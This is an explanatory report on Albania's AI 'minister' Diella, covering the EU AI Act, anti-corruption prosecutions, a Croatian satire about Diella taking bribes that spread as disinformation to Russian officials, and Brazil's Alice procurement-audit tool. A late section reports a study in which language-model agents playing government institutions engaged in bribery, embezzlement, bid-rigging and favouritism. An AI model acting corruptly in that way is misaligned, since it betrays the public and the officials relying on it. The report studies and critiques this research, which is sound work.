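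The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 but does not yet bind Albania. The European Commission cannot take legal action against a country for breaching EU law that does not yet bind it, according to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, a reply that dealt partly with an airport in a protected area. The Commission can raise such matters in the accession talks, and member states can refuse to close a chapter of the talks.

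The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict duties on a list of "high-risk" uses and sets much lighter requirements for most others. The high-risk list names particular public uses, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits, policing, border control and the work of courts, but not evaluating tenders. Software that ranks companies' bids for a road would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk class. MIR Online's statement that the law treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk, which would require human oversight, transparency and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, is therefore too broad. The chatbot on e-Albania would have a simpler duty, to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

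EUISS puts procurement among the "high-risk applications", which is best read as policy advice rather than a statement of what the AI Act requires. Brussels could still use the accession talks to insist on human sign-off. It might find better legal support in the EU's procurement rules, which entitle losing bidders to an explanation and a review. A government that could not explain how its software had ranked the offers would struggle to provide either.

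### SPAK and the Balluku trial

When EU institutions credit Albania with progress against corruption, they mostly mean SPAK's work. The 2025 enlargement report found that the prosecutors had "further consolidated" their results against high-level corruption and made "tangible progress towards a solid track record". SPAK also works with the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the EU budget, and the two have an arrangement to share information on cases involving EU money. Jones writes that few corruption cases reached prosecution before SPAK existed, because of bribery and political pressure, and cites a Euronews Albania poll in which more than half of Albanians expressed confidence in SPAK. Rama's government created SPAK after the 2016 justice reform, so Rama can fairly claim some of the credit, though for a much older and less eye-catching reform than Diella.

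The prosecutors' most prominent case involves Belinda Balluku, a former deputy prime minister. Rama kept her in that post and as minister of energy and infrastructure on the day he presented Diella. In November 2026 she was facing trial for corruption and money laundering in a case involving €400 million in public contracts, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026). No court has convicted her.

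The EU bases accession judgements on evidence like her case. In 2025 the Commission asked Albania to investigate and prosecute more corruption and to "secure more final convictions, in particular at high-level". Sending a former deputy prime minister to trial meets part of that request. The rest depends on whether the courts can reach a sound verdict without interference, and the Commission had reported that politicians and officials were increasingly trying to put pressure on the justice system.

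The Parliament raised the same concern in its June resolution. It asked that decisions on parliamentary immunity be taken "without political interference and without undue delay", and that nobody limit SPAK's investigative powers. Schieder's February draft did not include the passage on immunity, which names no deputy.

These demands are a better test of Rama's commitment than Diella is. His party's majority in parliament votes on immunity and on the laws that govern SPAK, and he may lose allies if he leaves the prosecutors alone, whereas he gave up very little to launch an avatar. The timing is also awkward, because a first verdict on Balluku might come before the end of 2027, when Albania hopes to close its accession talks, but a final one, after appeals, could easily come later.

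## Other governments: their reactions and their own uses of AI

Outside the European Union, the best-documented reaction from a foreign official came from Vyacheslav Volodin, speaker of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. In September 2025 he made a fairly ordinary argument against handing political decisions to machines. In December he repeated to Vladimir Putin, as fact, a corruption story that a Croatian satire site had invented. The purchasing software that other governments use is a better guide than these reactions to what Diella could become.

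### How a satirical story reached Putin

Volodin's first remarks came a week after Rama presented his cabinet, when a glitch in the Duma's electronic system prompted him to criticise AI. He said neural networks should not make decisions that call for "conscience and responsibility", according to The Moscow Times' *Senior Russian Lawmaker Rejects Idea of AI Deputies*. The newspaper linked this to Diella, but the remarks it quotes do not mention Albania. Volodin had long wanted a law on relations between people and robots, and he might well have said the same thing without Diella.

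Other powerful Russians were more open to the idea. That spring, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, had suggested that AI could replace half of the officials who do simple, routine work. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, said in 2023 that AI could eradicate bribery in public administration. That is close to Rama's promise, although Gref thought fully automated government was unrealistic.

On 8 December Volodin returned to the subject at a meeting of parliamentarians from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, with Putin present. He said that an EU country had "appointed" an AI as a minister and that it now faced accusations of embezzlement. Meduza's *Duma speaker warns Putin about Europe’s ‘AI minister’ corruption scandal* (2025) traced the claim to Newsbar, a Croatian website that publishes fictional news. Journalists at Provereno Media had reported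 the mistake first. Albania is not in the EU, no prosecutor had accused Diella of anything, and the Newsbar story was about a bribe, not embezzlement.

In Newsbar's story, Diella had taken 14 bitcoins, about €1.3 million, for the "algorithmic optimization" of a motorway tender. It had studied 30 years of procurement data and concluded that taking bribes was normal office procedure in the Balkans. ChatGPT would be its lawyer, and an old Casio calculator would take over its duties during the investigation.

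Ukrainian outlets including Glavkom, Channel 5, InfoResist and Bukvy ran a Newsbar story about the AI minister's corruption without saying it was satire, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian media spread news about the corruption of the Albanian AI minister*. Newsbar's own site describes its news as fictional. Several Russian Telegram channels with hundreds of thousands of followers each also picked up the story. In Azerbaijan, Modern.az's *AI-powered minister "was arrested"* (2025) credited Newsbar as if it were an ordinary news outlet.

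On 5 December the Pravda network reported the arrest as real news in several languages, including Albanian. The network consists of about 90 websites that automatically translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. Karaj (2026), in *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation*, counted at least five versions of the story, which mainly cited Telegram users. One of those users was Evgeny Popov, a television host and member of the Duma, which Volodin chairs.

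Nobody has established which version of the story Volodin or his staff saw, but Meduza thinks it was most likely one on a Telegram channel. Newsbar's jokes had passed for news on Russian Telegram before, and in October one about a snake that bit a Croatian man and died of alcohol poisoning drew several million views. Karaj argues that the Pravda network used the Diella story to discredit a country it treats as an adversary, and the story may have had that effect. But Ukrainian editors, who had no wish to help the Kremlin, also mistook the joke for news, so it could have reached Volodin without a planned campaign.

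The story was easy to believe because the true events behind it already sounded like satire. A government had given a cabinet title to a chatbot in folk costume, and the prime minister had announced that it was pregnant. Outlets such as Semafor had told readers that Diella would award all public tenders, so it seemed able to sell contracts. Newsbar also included Albania's real special prosecutors, who switched Diella to "offline mode" in Modern.az's retelling. The joke about the procurement data resembled a real warning from critics that software trained on corrupt awards would learn to favour the same firms.

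Eight days after Volodin spoke, SPAK announced its real case against officials at AKSHI. Karaj reports that the Pravda network later reused a New York Times article about that case, lending the invented scandal some credibility.

Meduza's debunking contained errors of its own. It said Diella's job is to audit contracts with private firms and flag or block questionable deals, but there is no public evidence for this. It also said Albania must introduce AI in procurement before a possible bid to join the EU, but Albania applied in 2009.

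Volodin used the story to argue for regulation. NotMoscow's *Russians are expecting growth! But it's negative* (2025) translates him as saying that there are "no basic laws" governing AI, robots and humans. Interfax's *State Duma speaker proposes studying China's AI regulation practices* (2025) reports that on the same day he praised China for protecting its sovereignty and citizens through AI regulation, but said he could not say the same of European countries. A story about a corrupt AI minister in an EU country suited that contrast, which may be why nobody checked it. His September argument doesn't depend on the story, though, and Albania's own Constitutional Court later held that a technological tool cannot take over public powers.

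### Brazil's Alice and other red-flag systems

Brazil has used software to look for fraud in public purchasing for about a decade, but people still choose the winning bids. The federal comptroller general's office (CGU) created the system, Alice, in 2014. The name comes from the Portuguese for "analyser of bids, contracts and tender notices". Roughly 500 tender notices appear every day, far more than CGU's auditing staff of about 1,157 could read closely.

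Alice's developers at CGU describe how it works in *ALICE* (Borges, Belga and colleagues). Each morning it collects documents from the main federal purchasing portals and the official gazette. Twice a day it runs 37 automated tests on them. Some tests search the text of a tender notice for suspicious clauses, such as a specification so detailed that it favours one supplier. Others check firms against government databases, including the lists of companies barred from public contracts. Another compares prices with past government purchases, allowing for quantity and location. Alice then emails its alerts to more than 900 users in 312 public bodies, and the most serious alerts automatically open a task in CGU's audit system. Auditors investigate the alerts and confirm or reject them.

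Many of the checks run as soon as a tender notice appears, so officials can correct the tender before anyone wins it. In one case an alert led auditors to examine the budget for a road project, and officials then cut the reference price by about R$100 million, according to Jornal Panorama Minas.

The reported results are large, but they measure different things. According to OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of public-sector innovations, Alice's alerts led officials to suspend or cancel bids worth more than R$9.7 billion between 2019 and 2022. CGU counted only R$1.3 billion of financial benefits for the same years. The smaller figure is the better measure of money saved, because an agency can correct a suspended tender and run it again. In 2024 Alice analysed 118,069 purchases, and auditors opened 206 preventive audits of purchases worth R$25.57 billion. The completed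 audits saved R$257 million, about one per cent of that value. For 2025, CGU's *Relatório de Gestão* (2026) credits Alice with contributing to benefits of R$2.98 billion, after CGU built the tool into the federal purchasing system so that buyers could see its warnings themselves.

OECD OPSI also reports that an audit based on an alert can take eight days, compared with more than 400 for a traditional one. This somewhat overstates how much time Alice saves, since checking one flagged tender is probably a much smaller job than a conventional audit.

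Alice also raises many false alarms. Two CGU auditors, Dantas and Martins, found in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice* that 76.4 per cent of the alerts they checked were wrong. An alert about a purchase of laptops was justified, for example, but alerts about LED lamps and lift maintenance were not. They checked only 17 alerts, all from 2021, at three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies, which they chose partly because the data were easy to get. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than nine in ten. The auditors still judged Alice worthwhile, because the savings exceeded the value of the time they spent on it.

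That conclusion depends on an auditor being able to dismiss a bad alert, so it would not apply to software that awards contracts. Albania could have copied Alice without having to create a virtual minister or decide who is responsible for an automated award.

Brazil also has software better suited to detecting the kind of scheme Albanian prosecutors allege at AKSHI, in which winners were chosen in advance and rivals frightened off. The competition authority's Projeto Cérebro looks for signs of a cartel, such as firms that hold back bids, take turns winning, or submit offers meant to lose. Dantas and Martins report that it was the basis for a 2018 operation in which the authority found suspicious behaviour by 13 companies and evidence of collusion in 50 tenders. Alice's developers still listed a collusion test among their future plans.

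A newer version of Alice uses large language models, the same kind of technology as Diella. Brazil's federal audit court, TCU, has developed its own branch of Alice since 2016. It presented the new version in November 2025 as a pilot with eight organisations (TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025)). One AI agent sorts purchases into categories, a second compares similar items to find unusual prices, and a third reviews the categories every week, with a human approving any changes to them. TCU's procurement auditors said they could complete four investigations in the three hours that one used to take. A state audit court confirmed a case of overpricing through field inspections.

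TCU says the system succeeds 70 to 75 per cent of the time and calls this a "sweet spot", arguing that greater precision would cost too much. It doesn't define success clearly, and elsewhere in the presentation it gives the same range for reading scanned documents. The argument is sound for a tool that helps auditors decide where to look, but a losing bidder would not accept it as an explanation for a rejected offer.

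China seems to be using AI for a similar purpose. According to a 2026 Reuters headline, the country has enlisted AI "to sniff out corruption in public bidding". *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) cites the headline as an example of AI in government. The headline describes detecting corruption, as in Brazil, not awarding contracts.

### Chatbots with official titles

Other governments had already given software human job titles. Kayser-Bril's AlgorithmWatch article, *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, compares Diella with Romania's Ion, which the government presented in March 2023 as the world's first AI councillor. Ion's task was to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. The prime minister's "live" conversation with it later turned out to have been staged, and by early 2025 its website no longer responded.

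Ukraine's foreign ministry appointed a "digital person", Victoria AI (also known as Victoria Shi), to provide information on consular matters, according to a headline on dev.ua. A mistake by Victoria could send someone to the wrong office or leave them with the wrong papers, but it has no power over public money. The Futian district of Shenzhen, in China, announced 70 AI "employees" that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

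From what is publicly known, Diella, like Victoria, answers questions from the public. If it chose who receives public contracts, as Rama promised, it would have more power than Alice, Ion or Victoria, none of which does this. Much of the foreign argument about Diella arose because some commentators judged Rama's promise while others judged the existing chatbot. Bojana Zorić, an analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies, called the appointment "huge" and a possible precedent, but warned against treating Diella as a substitute for human judgement (EUISS).

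Judging by what was promised, Kayser-Bril thought Diella would probably decide, at least in part, which bids win, and that this set it apart from earlier avatars. Officials and a firm normally have to agree to fix a tender, which is risky because any of them may talk. He argued that a government controlling an unauditable program could instead favour a firm by changing the code or the training data, "without leaving a trace". This may be too pessimistic about detection, since whoever made the change could also talk.

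He also wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if Diella outlived most other political avatars. Diella has kept its title for more than a year, but that doesn't support his theory, because it has had no known part in tenders that anyone could rig. The constitutional ruling and Rama's continued enthusiasm are enough to explain its survival.

### AI agents in simulated governments

Rama's case for Diella assumed that a program cannot be corrupt because it has no relatives to favour. S P and Kumaraguru, two researchers in India, tested something close to the claim that a program cannot be corrupt. They cite Albania's appointment and Brazil's Alice among the signs that governments have begun to use AI in narrow administrative work, and they asked how language models would behave with more authority.

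The researchers assigned AI agents to play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament. The agents read a shared account of events and wrote what they would do, then a separate "game master" worked out the consequences without introducing any corruption of its own. The study compared three invented systems of government: a "communist" one with concentrated executive power and a centrally planned economy, a "socialist" one with an elected legislature and a mixed economy, and a "federal" one with powers separated as in the United States. Another AI model judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts for corruption.

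The table gives the share of simulation runs in which the judge found at least one instance of what the paper calls core corruption, which includes bribery, embezzlement, bid-rigging and favouritism.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
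| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, leaving aside models that always fail, the structure of government matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Excluding the 4B model, which failed in every run, failure rates in the communist system ranged from 10 to 100 per cent across models, while no single model's rate varied by more than 60 points between systems. They also argue that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm weak constraints, but the larger 9B model did slightly better than the 4B, and Claude, probably the most capable of the six, had the lowest rate in two of the three systems.

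The samples are small, at eight to twelve runs per combination. Claude's zero in the socialist system comes from ten runs, so its true rate could be as high as about 30 per cent. One bad segment marks a whole run as corrupt, so longer transcripts give a model more chances to fail. The federal system also had more agents than the others, with 28 against 21 and 23. The AI judge was reasonably reliable. People who checked 200 segments agreed with 82 per cent of its corruption findings, and it caught 74 per cent of the cases they identified. The researchers say that simple safeguards, such as a written rule against bribes and collusion, helped in some settings but did not consistently prevent severe failures. They planned to compare safeguards but list the scores as not reported.

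A larger doubt is that the models were in effect writing a story about politics, and such stories contain a lot of corruption. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-5-mini without the political labels and saw a similar pattern, which makes the labels a less likely cause. But this result does not show that a model comparing real bids under fixed rules would invent a bribe.

Still, the study is enough to reject the idea that software cannot be corrupted because it has no relatives. It sensibly recommends that governments test a system under realistic pressure before giving it authority, keep auditable records, and have humans oversee important decisions. Nobody is publicly known to have tested Diella this way.

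### What Canadian and Chinese commentators asked

In *Democracy Meets AI*, written at Carleton University in Ottawa, Nikolic drew a lesson for Canada, whose 2025 budget set aside $925.6 million over five years for "sovereign" public AI infrastructure. He wrote that Canadians should watch for a less obvious form of the same mistake rather than laugh at Diella. A government can treat a large budget and a branded national cloud as proof that it controls its AI, when American companies may still own the underlying models and infrastructure. His test is whether people can contest what such systems do and whether enforceable law governs them.

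The parallel is a little loose, because a data centre doesn't make decisions, and a government can explain its decisions or refuse to whether it owns its servers or rents them from Microsoft. The more useful part of Nikolic's comparison is Canada's directive on automated decisions, which requires departments to assess the effects of an automated system, document it, and provide another way to do the same job when decisions may affect people's rights or interests. A similar rule in Albania would force the government to answer many of the questions critics have asked about Diella since 2025.

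Nikolic also takes up the researcher Vera Tika's argument that the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, makes the technology look like care and service instead of control, and that opponents risk seeming hostile to progress. The image hasn't silenced Albania's opposition, but it may have helped abroad.

In July 2026 the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) published a video feature, *对话｜请人工智能反腐，这个国家用上“AI部长”能奏效吗？* (2026), asking whether an "AI minister" could work against corruption. Its reporters interviewed Albanian officials and cybersecurity experts about the experiment and its difficulties. According to the introduction, Diella is responsible for public procurement and the "bold attempt" has been running for months. But only the chatbot had been running, so it was too early to ask whether Diella worked against corruption in tenders.
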